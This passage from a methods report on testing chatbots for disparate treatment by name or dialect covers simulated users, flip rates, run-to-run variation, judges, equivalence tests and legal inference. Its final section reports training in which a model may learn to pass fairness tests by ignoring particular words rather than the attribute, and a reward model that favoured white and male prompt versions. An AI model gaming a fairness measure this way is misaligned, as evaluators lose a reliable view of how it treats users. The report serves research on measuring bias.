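*SAGE* (2025) notes that simulators may produce stereotyped users when their instructions mention a minority group, and that models tend to imitate majority groups more accurately. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, considers this risk greater for users who belong to several groups at once. *Who's Asking?* (2025) bases its simulated questions on the user's role instead of demographic descriptions.

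Seshadri and colleagues show how much a short description can matter. They told the simulator a first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, and ran the 18 tasks again. The agent succeeded 55.6% of the time with simulated Indian customers, 51.1% with Kenyan ones and 47.8% with Nigerian ones. With real participants from these countries, it succeeded 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7% of the time. A tester relying on the simulation would have reported a gap of nearly 8 points between Indian and Nigerian customers, compared with 2.5 points among real people. The simulated results varied by 4 to 7 points from run to run, so some of the larger gap may be due to chance.

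The researchers saw no obvious stereotypes in the simulated customers' language, so reading the transcripts is not enough to show that a simulator simulates the groups alike. The description didn't consistently improve realism either. It reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan ones.

### Hiding the attribute from the simulator

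The most direct remedy is to give the cue only to the chatbot. The tester puts "User name is Lakisha" in the chatbot's memory and tells the simulator only the goal and the facts it needs, such as income and preferred area. The simulated users then follow the same policy in both arms, so their behavior can differ only because of chance or a difference in the chatbot's replies.

The chatbot may reveal the user's name to the simulator, such as by starting a reply with "Hi Lakisha". Software can replace the name with a placeholder before the simulator reads the reply, and put it back if the simulator has to sign a form. It should also replace "Ms" and "Mr". It shouldn't remove the substance of a reply, even if the substance hints at the user's race. If the chatbot recommends Black neighbourhoods only to Lakisha, her response to those recommendations is part of the total effect.

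To test dialect, the simulator can write in standard English, and an extra step can convert each message into the dialect before the chatbot sees it. The simulator's copy of the conversation keeps the standard version, so the simulator has no dialect to imitate or exaggerate.

Some tasks require users to reveal a personal attribute, such as their religion when they ask how to fast safely during Ramadan. For these tasks, a branching script is safer than a simulator because the tester can read every message the user might send.

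### Writing style as measurable rates

If the two users are supposed to write differently, the tester should specify how, because a description such as "a Black woman from Chicago" leaves the model to guess the style. An instruction such as "short messages, few polite phrases, hedges rarely" doesn't mention a group, and software can check whether the simulator followed it by counting these features.

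*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on eight types of customer, such as an anxious one and a busy one. One set of instructions described each type with adjectives and sample phrases. The second specified a level, from "none" to "high", for each of eight features: questions, message length, hedging, politeness, filler words, capital letters, internet abbreviations and emotional tone. It also included rules against slipping back into the voice of a helpful assistant. Ten models played the customers in 4,103 conversations with five customer-service agents.

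To test whether the simulators followed their instructions, the researchers ranked the customers on each feature twice, first by the level they were assigned and then by the level they showed. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation rose from 0.15 with descriptions to 0.57 with levels for GPT-5 mini, and from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5. Six of the ten models improved. Google's Gemini and Gemma models stayed close to zero with both methods, so testers need to check a simulator before relying on it.

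The rules against sounding like an assistant helped too. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 mini, the correlation was 0.18 with descriptions, 0.49 with levels alone and 0.62 with levels and rules.

A simulator can hit its targets and still sound artificial. Some simulators repeated "Thank you so much!" to be polite, or began sentences with "um" to add filler. Konnelly and colleagues call their work a pilot study. Its simulated customers represent personality types rather than demographic groups, so it doesn't show that target rates can reproduce how Black or White users write.

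Both arms should have the same rates of traits such as politeness unless the tester has data on how each group writes. If a tester sets Lakisha's politeness to "low" by intuition, the stereotype comes from the simulator's instructions instead of the simulator itself.

### Several simulators and a check with people

The tester can repeat the test with simulators from several companies, using the same simulator in both arms of each run. If Lakisha gets fewer viewings with three simulators and there is no gap with the fourth, the tester should report all four results. Agreement among simulators makes it less likely that the finding is an artifact of one model. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, it can't replace a check with people when the claim is about real users, and simulators share some faults. If the simulated users are all too patient, every run may miss the same gap.

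Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for a broad test and people for a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and both easy and hard cases. In a counterfactual test, people can type the messages for perhaps a tenth of the scenarios, while the software randomly assigns a hidden name to each chat. The tester can then check whether the gap between names is in the same direction and of similar size to the one found with simulated users on the same scenarios.

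The tester should also compare how people and simulators behave, such as how often they ask again after a refusal. *VERA-MH* warns that it is unclear what should count as realistic. Transcripts of talk therapy, for example, are a poor standard because people are usually much more direct with chatbots. The best comparison is with people doing the same task with the same chatbot.

These people should come from every group in the test, because a change that makes a simulator more like one group can make it less like another. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

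## Telling a difference in treatment from chance

A chatbot can offer Emily a viewing and refuse Lakisha purely by chance, even when the user's messages are realistic. If it offers viewings to 80% of users under either name, two independent conversations end differently 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). One pair of conversations is therefore very weak evidence for or against disparate treatment.

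### Why the flip rate hardly moves

Many studies run one pair of conversations for each of many scenarios and report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which a yes-or-no outcome differs between arms. Discrimination barely changes this rate. If the chatbot says yes to 80% of users in both arms, the expected flip rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If it says yes to 90% in arm A and 70% in arm B, the expected flip rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%, only two points higher despite the 20-point gap.

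Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why. If p and q are the chances of a yes in the two arms, then:

Expected flip rate = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The term 2p(1 − p) is how often two runs in arm A disagree, and 2q(1 − q) is the same for arm B. In the example, these are 18% and 42%, which average 30%. The name's effect, a 20-point gap between the arms, adds only its square, 0.2² or 4 points, and a 10-point gap would add only 1 point.

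A tester who measures run-to-run variation should therefore measure it in both arms. Someone who repeated only arm B would find 42% disagreement between runs, which is higher than the 34% flip rate, and might conclude that the name made no difference.

It is much more informative to count the two kinds of mismatch separately:

| Share of pairs | Both arms 80% | Arm A 90%, arm B 70% |
|---|---|---|
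| Yes only in arm A | 16% | 27% |
| Yes only in arm B | 16% | 7% |
| Flip rate | 32% | 34% |
| Signed difference | 0 points | 20 points |

McNemar's test compares the 27 mismatched pairs that favour one arm with the 7 that favour the other. If the name has no effect, each mismatched pair is equally likely to favour either arm, so the 34 pairs should split roughly 17 to 17. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 7 would then happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. One conversation per arm in each of 100 different scenarios is enough for this test, but the result can't show which scenarios account for the difference.

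A signed difference can also miss discrimination. For example, a chatbot might favour Emily by 20 points when users ask about studios and Lakisha by 20 points when they ask about family flats. With equal numbers of each enquiry, the average gap is zero, although the chatbot discriminates in both cases, like the employer in *Bostock* who mistreats both Hannah and Bob. Repeated runs would reveal the problem. If the flip rate were 34% and the average disagreement within arms 30%, the difference would be 0.04, and its square root gives the typical gap of 20 points, regardless of direction.

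### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in simulated clinical agents that assess a patient, order tests, decide on admission, prescribe drugs and write notes. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. For a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither model size nor maker explained the ranking. Later decisions depended on earlier ones, so these figures include differences that built up during a run, as they would in a conversation.

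Most of the variation came from a few borderline decisions. The Haiku model gave the same result all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The least stable decision, at 17.9%, was whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. High variation can therefore be a sign that the tester has defined the outcome badly.

Testers can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Replies from a model on a commercial service still disagreed with each other in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the Haiku model's disagreement, but users get only one reply, so this tests a different system from the one they use.

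The better remedy is to keep the product's normal settings, repeat the conversations and compare averages, because an average becomes less noisy with more runs. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), repeating the unchanged prompts moved the models' average choices by 1.1 to 2.5 points across three sets of questions, while the influences under test moved them by 12.3 to 17.7 points.

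### Comparing a name change with a rewording

Models also change their answers when the wording changes in ways unrelated to identity. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

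Yang and colleagues then reanalysed a benchmark that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text, and only 5 of 120 tests found a significantly larger effect from the edit. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The method can still detect bias. It found a small but clear effect of gender, in the expected direction, when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

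Repeating identical text measures how much a model's answers vary because of random sampling, and paraphrasing measures how much they vary with wording. A test for disparate treatment has to rule out both as explanations for a difference. If a model gives a worse answer because of the spelling of "Lakisha" but treats other Black-sounding names like White-sounding ones, race probably did not cause the difference. Averaging the signed difference over many names removes much of this problem, because quirks of individual names tend to cancel out and an effect of race does not.

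When the tester can see the model's probabilities, comparing them is more sensitive than counting changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the count misses the shift.

### The contact-centre study

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, the study of models that grade call-centre agents, relies on flip rates. The researchers gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and asked questions such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. Flip rates averaged over 13 features ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%, but only four of those features (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability) are protected attributes. Adding notes from the agent's earlier coaching, such as "needs more empathy", had the largest effect, flipping 16.4% of judgments.

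The researchers also ran the original transcripts several times with the same prompt. They reported this variation beside the flip rates but did not subtract it:

| Model | Average flip rate | Variation with an unchanged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Much of DeepSeek-R1's flip rate could be chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave consistent answers to unchanged prompts, so random sampling can't explain its flips, but sensitivity to wording could. The paper interprets the excess over the baseline as evidence of unfairness, but the excess doesn't justify that conclusion without a comparison with harmless edits.

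One of the 13 features can serve as such a comparison. When the researchers added irrelevant details, such as the time of the call and the weather, the models' confidence scores moved by an average of 4.84 points out of 100. Changing the agent's gender moved them by 4.12 points, and repeating the same prompt moved them by 3.38. Changing the gender therefore affected confidence no more than adding irrelevant details did.

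These scores average absolute differences, so they are positive even when the differences are random. They also don't show which group was marked down, so a model that marks women down gets the same score as one that marks men down by the same amount. Adding phrases such as "Inshallah" to a change of name raised the flip rate for religion from 6.25% to 9.24%, but it also changed more of the text.

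### The OpenAI name study

Eloundou and colleagues used a signed measure in their study of ChatGPT, released in October 2024 and formally published in 2025. They collected 1.1 million English prompts sent by paying users between late 2023 and early January 2024. A model sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The researchers then used six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, to generate new replies to each first message under names typical of different groups.

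GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs. For each pair, it judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and which way round. The researchers then calculated:

Net rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that reverse it

In the earlier "ECE" example, chance alone produces as many pairs that reverse the stereotype as pairs that match it, so the net rate is zero. Across the 66 tasks, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as matching ones, so chance explained little of what GPT-4o flagged.

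In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for story writing with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all chats can therefore hide a higher rate in one kind of request. The rates were roughly twice as high when the name was in GPT-4o mini's memory as when it was in a profile, although the same tasks ranked high either way.

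To check the measure, the researchers compared four models with their earlier versions from before the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's final behaviour. The finished versions showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias on the selected tasks. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race.

The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o agreed less well with people:

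| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o's and people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 |
| Asian and White users | 0.75 |
| Black and White users | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and White users | 0.34 |

GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes less often for race than for gender in most areas, but a judge that doesn't recognise what people find stereotypical would also produce low rates. Eloundou and colleagues say that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. For Hispanic users, however, Llama 3.1 405B's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, twice that of GPT-4o. The samples were small (50 pairs of replies for gender), so these results support trying several judges but are not enough to rank them.

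All six models are now several generations old, so the rates are history.

### Judges that can see the cue

At first, Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which group had received each reply, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again when they swapped the groups, contradicting itself. They solved this by hiding which group had received each reply and asking GPT-4o to match the replies to the groups by stereotype. They also showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first.

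A judge that reads a whole conversation has many more chances to see the cue. The assistant may greet Lakisha by name, and her dialect appears in every message she sends. Software can replace names with a placeholder. To hide dialect, the tester can show the judge only the assistant's replies, or replace the user's messages with a standard English version that a person has checked. Narrow factual questions, such as "Did the assistant offer a time for a viewing?", leave less room for bias than a request to rate helpfulness.

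Errors that are equally common in both arms usually shrink a gap. If a judge misses 10% of successes and wrongly reports success in 10% of failures, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. Unequal errors can create a gap where none exists. If 80% of users in each arm get a viewing, but the judge misses 10% of Emily's successes and 15% of Lakisha's, it will report success rates of 72% and 68%.

To check whether the name itself affects the judge's scores, the tester can take finished transcripts, change only the name the judge sees, and have it score both versions. Any consistent difference comes from the judge, because the chatbot's conduct is the same in both. People should also score a sample from each arm without seeing the cue, since the judge can agree well with people overall but poorly for one group.

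### What to measure over a whole conversation

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* shows why refusals alone are a poor measure of disparate treatment. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered all 30 career questions for all eight identities, but when the researchers counted words such as "might" and "could", they found that GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men.

Whether the hedging was worse treatment depends on the advice. Hedging may make good advice less useful, or it may accurately reflect uncertainty. The study used a single reply for each question and identity, so it can support an average comparison over the 30 questions, but not a claim about any one of them.

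A conversation offers several outcomes, and each can mislead if it stands alone:

| Outcome | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the user got the viewing, refund or correct form | Treats a struggle and an easy success alike |
| Number of turns | Messages until success, or until the user gives up | Users who give up early look efficiently served |
| Refusals | Full refusals, partial refusals and referrals elsewhere | Often near zero in both arms for ordinary requests |
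| Accuracy | Share of factual claims that match a prepared answer | Short, vague replies contain few errors |
| Tone | Hedging, politeness, warmth or discouragement | A measurable difference may be too small for users to notice |
| Effort | Words typed, documents supplied and questions answered | Some questions lead to better advice |

Success and number of turns are best reported together. The tester can report the share of users in each arm who had succeeded after one message, after two, and so on up to a fixed limit. Users who gave up stay in the total and count as failures.

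A chatbot can treat users unequally even when it fulfills every request, by requiring more effort from some of them. For example, it may find flats for both Lakisha and Emily but ask only Lakisha for proof of income. The tester should count such demands separately from questions that any user would need to answer, such as the date of the move.

### How many independent observations there are

A ten-turn conversation is a single observation. If the first reply is cold, the next nine may be too, so counting each reply separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Turn-by-turn figures can show where a gap arises, but the main test should use one result per conversation.

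Conversations that share a scenario are not fully independent either, because the effect of a name can depend on the request. Let S be the number of scenarios, R the number of runs per scenario in each arm, and τ the standard deviation of the true gap from one scenario to another. If the chatbot says yes with a probability of about p in both arms, the uncertainty in the average gap is approximately:

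Standard error = √[τ²/S + 2p(1 − p)/(S × R)]

More runs shrink only the second term. With p = 0.8 and a τ of 10 points:

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario in each arm | Conversations per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

A thousand conversations spread over 200 scenarios are more informative than ten thousand over 20. A tester who ignored which scenario each conversation came from would report a standard error of 1.8 points in the first row and claim significance too often.

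Bellibatlu and colleagues handled this by resampling whole cases. 5,000 times, they drew 16 cases at random from their 16, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate of disagreement. The rate in the original 16 cases was 8.7%, and the middle 95% of the resampled rates ran from 5.6% to 11.7%, a wide range for a figure based on 4,320 comparisons. An earlier attempt with only four cases had given a rate of 13.6% and ranked the six decisions differently.

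Names, like scenarios, are a source of chance variation. With two names per group, even a thousand conversations show how the chatbot reacts to only two names from each group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses two names per group to help separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of the group, but more names would do this much better. The analysis should resample both scenarios and names, or include both as sources of variation in a statistical model.

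Testing many outcomes and groups also increases the risk of false alarms. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, reanalyse a pilot study in which 96 Californian lawyers each received an email from someone accused of drink-driving. The emails signalled the sender's race, sex and income in all eight combinations. Lawyers replied to 18 of the 48 emails with White-sounding names and 9 of the 48 with Black-sounding names. The gap is 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 37), so the difference by race is just statistically significant when tested on its own.

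But the design allows seven tests, because race, sex and income can each have an effect alone or in combination. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.7%. The gap by race has a p-value of about 4%, so it doesn't meet the corrected threshold.

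A chatbot test with six outcomes, four groups and ten tasks has 240 comparisons, and would produce about 12 false positives at the 5% threshold if there were no real differences. If researchers choose one main outcome and one main comparison before collecting replies, they don't have to correct that result for multiple comparisons. They can then use the other 239 to suggest what to test next. Showing that a gap is negligible, rather than just undetected, requires an equivalence test and often a larger sample.

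### Whether one user would have been treated differently

Averages don't show how many users the name affected. If the chatbot says yes to 90% of users in arm A and 70% in arm B, the name might change the outcome for 20% of users, all of whom lose a viewing, or for 40%, with 30% of all users losing a viewing and 10% gaining one. Even when both arms are at 80%, the name could change the outcome for anywhere from 0% to 40% of users.

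More runs cannot show what would have happened in this particular conversation under another name, because each run draws new random numbers. To answer that question, the tester has to define what it means to keep the model's randomness the same when the name changes.

One way to do this is the Gumbel-max method. For each possible next word v, the software takes the logarithm of the model's probability P(v), adds a random number Gᵥ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel, and picks the word with the highest total:

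Next word = the v with the largest log P(v) + Gᵥ

This method produces each word exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. The tester can save the random numbers from Lakisha's conversation, change her name to Emily and generate the reply again with the same numbers. If nobody saved the random numbers from an old conversation, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to draw a set that would have produced the observed text. The paper distinguishes a reply generated with these numbers from an ordinary rerun under another name, which changes both the name and the random numbers.

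The method depends on an assumption called counterfactual stability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that picks word A with 60% probability and word B with 40%. Suppose the model picked A, and changing the prompt would have raised A's probability to 70%. Under counterfactual stability, the model would still have picked A, because the change only made A more likely.

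No experiment on the model's replies can confirm this, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a one-word answer is "yes" 90% of the time in arm A and 70% in arm B. Gumbel-max changes the answer for 20% of users, the smallest share possible. Another program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" in arm A if it is below 0.9, and in arm B if it is above 0.3. Each arm's rate of "yes" answers would stay the same, but the answer would change for 40% of users. The share of affected users therefore depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into words.

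Longer replies are harder still. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the words of the original reply more likely to reappear, and proposes counterfactuals at a more abstract level than individual words. Each random number is also tied to a position in the text, so if Emily's reply has one extra word near the start, every later number applies to a different part of the sentence. In later turns, the method must also be applied to the user's choices, which is possible with a simulated user but not with a person.

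Shared random numbers are still useful for measuring averages, even without counterfactual stability. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses the same seed, the number that starts the software's random sequence, in both arms of every comparison. In the example of 90% and 70%, using the same Gumbel numbers in both arms would cut the number of pairs needed for a given precision by almost half. The advantage fades in long conversations as the texts diverge.

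The averages also limit what can be true of individual cases. The chatbot refuses 30% of users in arm B, 20 points more than in arm A, so at least 20% of all users must be people it refuses in arm B but would have accepted in arm A. At least two-thirds of those refused in arm B would therefore have had a viewing under the other name, however the software uses its random numbers. If the chatbot accepted 80% of users in arm A and 70% in arm B, the same reasoning would guarantee only one-third, and a particular user's refusal might well have happened under either name.

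## What the results can prove

Suppose a letting agency's chatbot offers viewings to Emily and Lakisha equally often, in a test with plenty of names, scenarios and repetitions. This result supports only the claim that the chatbot's replies to these messages did not vary much with these names. Each broader claim, up to the claim that the chatbot doesn't discriminate, requires another assumption.

### From equal replies to a fair product

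| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| Replies to these messages did not vary much with these names | None, if the sample was large enough |
| The chatbot ignores race in these messages | Other cues, such as dialect, would give the same result |
| It ignores race throughout a conversation | No gap opens in later turns |
| It ignores race in every task | Requests outside the test would give the same result |
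| It treats real users equally | People write and react much as the test's users did |
| The product treats real users equally | The tested version had the same instructions, memory and tools as the one customers use |
| The product will go on treating them equally | Updates will not change its behaviour |

Each of these six assumptions can be false. Two cues for the same group can give opposite results, and simulated users are often more patient than people. A copy of a product can also fail to reproduce the product's worst failure, as the copy of Amazon's Rufus did. Even if each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true would be only 53% (0.9⁶).

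Most studies test only a few conditions. Abdullah X, who compared surnames associated with Chile's elite with common ones, planned to check whether the results held up in repeated runs, in English and with another company hosting one of the models. The plan allowed these checks only if spending had not passed $6.75, but the account had already spent $7.10, so they never ran. The paper limits its conclusions to the models, hosts, language and prompts in the main test, and states that small average effects there cannot establish fairness in deployment.

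A tester can replace most of the assumptions with evidence by adding a second cue, more turns or more tasks, or by testing the live product. But a tester can't check the assumption about updates until an update is released, so the agency would have to repeat the test after each one and include the version and date in its claim.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The first row of the table also needs careful reading, because a small test can easily miss a large gap. If a tester runs 100 conversations per arm and half the conversations in each arm lead to a viewing, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points. If the true rates were 55% and 45%, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time, so a company that wanted a clean result could get one by running very few conversations.

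An equivalence test removes this incentive. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin unless there is strong enough evidence that it is smaller. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap beyond the margin in favour of Emily and the other to rule out one in favour of Lakisha. The chatbot passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

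The number of independent conversations needed in each arm, if the chatbot truly treats both arms alike, is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here p is the chance of a viewing and Δ is the margin. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of passing a chatbot whose gap is as large as the margin. For a 5% risk, it is 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of passing a chatbot that has no gap. For 80% power, each of the two one-sided tests can fail 10% of the time, which makes z₂ 1.282. With p near 50% and a margin of 2 points:

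n = 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 10,700

With 10,700 conversations per arm, the standard error is 0.68 points, so the chatbot passes if the observed gap is less than about 0.9 points in either direction. The number rises steeply if the margin is narrower or the chatbot has a small true gap:

| Margin | True gap | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 0 | 10,700 |
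| 2 points | 1 point | 30,900 |
| 1 point | 0 | 42,800 |

These figures assume that conversations are independent. If the true gap typically varies by 10 points between scenarios, a tester generalising from 200 scenarios to others would have a standard error of at least 0.71 points, however often they ran each one. The 2-point test would therefore need more scenarios as well as more conversations.

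In Abdullah X, the margin was a tenth of a standard deviation of the models' scores, and the three models that didn't pass failed for different reasons. For GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, the confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the gaps were within the margin. GPT-5.4 Nano scored elite surnames 1.3 points lower on average, but the interval ran from 6.9 points lower to 4.4 points higher. Llama 4 Maverick had a small but statistically significant gap in favour of elite surnames (0.146 points, p = 0.04). At 0.095 standard deviations, the estimate was just inside the margin, but the confidence interval extended beyond the margin. A conventional test would have cleared both GPT models and flagged Llama, although the data allow much larger gaps for the GPT models.

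### Who sets the margin

No formula can determine how large a gap is acceptable. With a margin of 2 points, up to 2,000 people in every 100,000 enquiries from Lakisha's group could lose a viewing because of their names. A company has an interest in a wide margin because its product is more likely to pass and the test needs fewer conversations. A 5-point margin needs only about a sixth as many as a 2-point margin. It is better for a regulator, or a panel that includes people from the affected groups, to set the margin before anyone sees the data.

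The margin should also be in units that mean something to users. A tenth of a standard deviation was sensible for Abdullah X's study, because the models scored applications on very different scales. But an applicant can't tell from that figure how many people would lose a university place. A difference within the margin can also still be illegal, because Title VII protects each individual.

Averages are especially likely to miss rare, severe harms. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of Lakisha's conversations and none of Emily's. With 10,700 conversations per arm, it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points almost every time, because the gap is only 1 point. Tests for such harms need their own, much narrower margin.

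For still rarer harms, even a large test may contain no examples. If none of 10,700 conversations includes dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,700 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Among a million users, that would be about 280 people. Testers can look for these harms more efficiently by writing scenarios in which a mistake would be dangerous and having people read every reply that a filter flags. This can find failures but doesn't estimate how common they are among ordinary users.

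### Why a positive result supports a stronger conclusion

A tester can show that a chatbot sometimes treats users differently because of a name by finding one setting in which the difference reliably appears, but showing that it never does would require testing every setting. If the chatbot quotes Lakisha a larger deposit than Emily in a well-run test, the finding holds even if the chatbot treats them equally in 50 other tasks. By itself, though, the finding doesn't show how many real users pay more, or whether the same happens in other tasks.

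A company faced with a positive result might object that the cue was confounded, because "Lakisha" can also suggest poverty or age. Testers can address this objection by using matched names and a second type of cue. The objection may carry less weight in law than in science. Kline and Walters think that even if names influence an employer only as a sign of parental background, courts would probably see the use of names in hiring as a pretext for discrimination, and they cite a 2006 appeals court ruling in a case against the retailer Target. It is less clear how courts would apply this to a chatbot.

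The company might also argue that the attribute was relevant to the answer. The labels that Demir and colleagues gave their 2,582 pairs of prompts address this question before testing:

| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replies should be equivalent | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Replies should differ | 379 | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

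A gap in the first group is hard to defend as useful personalisation. A gap in the third group may be harmless, so the tester would need to show that one set of replies was worse. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable value judgements. Someone who thinks Black and white users need different savings advice, for example, would dispute some of the labels. Labelling the questions in advance stops either side from choosing labels to suit the result, though it doesn't end that dispute.

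The third objection is that the gap is trivial. With 100,000 conversations per arm, a gap of half a point is statistically significant, so significance alone is little evidence that the gap matters. The tester can reply with the size of the gap, its confidence interval and the margin, which should be the same margin used to define a pass. A gap below the margin can still matter if it comes from a few scenarios with large gaps or affects a large number of people. Otherwise, the tester should concede that it is trivial.

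### From an average to one employer or one chatbot

Courts and regulators usually want to know about a particular employer, not the market average. Kline and Walters show how much a résumé experiment can reveal about one employer. Suppose an employer calls back both applicants with White-sounding names and neither of the two with Black-sounding names. If the two callbacks were assigned at random among the four applicants, this pattern would occur one time in six, so it is weak evidence by itself.

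They strengthen it with data on other employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 34% of the employers that called back exactly two applicants chose only the White ones. Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers that called back two were not discriminating. Bayes' rule, which combines these figures, gives:

Chance that the employer is not discriminating ≤ (1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

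At least 73% of employers with this pattern were therefore discriminating. In a more recent experiment, the figure was at least 85%. But under a different statistical model of that experiment, the chance that such an employer was discriminating was 62%, or 80% if the rejected Black applicants had better qualifications than the White ones. The conclusion about a single employer thus depends on how the analyst models the others, and an employer might reasonably object to a finding that relies on its competitors' behaviour.

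Sending more applications to each employer makes it easier to identify those that discriminate. In the study's preferred model, 17% of employers discriminate by race. With ten applications to each job, a regulator could identify 7% to 10% of the discriminators while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, that means catching only 12 to 17 of the 170 that discriminate and accusing at most one or two of the 830 that don't. A conventional rule that accused every employer whose result was significant at the 1% level would make more accusations, but most of them would be wrong.

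A chatbot can answer thousands of applications, so the tester no longer needs data from other employers. If a chatbot offers viewings to 80% of 2,000 users in one arm and 70% of 2,000 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and chance can't plausibly explain the 10-point gap. The result concerns this chatbot alone, so the objection about competitors no longer applies.

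Running thousands of queries also creates a problem with the definition of discrimination. Kline and Walters count an employer as discriminating if its two callback probabilities differ at all. This works when each employer gets ten applications, because only large differences are detectable. But almost any language model will treat two sets of names slightly differently, and enough queries will detect the difference. Testers therefore need a margin to conclude that a chatbot discriminates, just as they do to conclude that it doesn't.

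Comparisons across systems become useful again when a regulator has to monitor hundreds of letting agencies and can send only a few queries to each. Kline and Walters suggest deciding how serious a false accusation is relative to a missed discriminator, then investigating whenever the probability of discrimination is high enough to justify the risk of error. An investigation could start with a few thousand more queries.

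### Training to the test

Once developers know how testers measure equal treatment, they can train for it. This is desirable if the model learns to ignore race and sex where they are irrelevant, but it may instead learn to ignore particular words. Demir and colleagues' October 2026 study helps to show the difference, because they trained models on pairs of prompts that stated race or sex explicitly, such as "I'm a black person" and "I'm a white person".

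They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that did not refer to people. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a second model (the reward model) scores each reply and the first model learns to write replies that score higher. Ordinary training of this kind made the model more helpful, but also increased the differences between its replies to the two versions of a prompt. The reward model contributed to this increase. When it scored an identical reply under both versions, it gave the higher score to the white version in 69.0% of comparisons by race and to the male version in 73.8% of comparisons by sex.

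Demir and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the differences. One of them, Response Matching, penalised the model for giving different probabilities to the next word in the two versions. It performed well on tests with fixed answers but much worse on open-ended replies. When the prompt asked about the role of a "male change management executive", the reply covered strategy and risk, but for a "female change management executive" it brought up gender inclusion under nearly every heading. The average difference in word probabilities was small, but a few different words early on led to a different answer.

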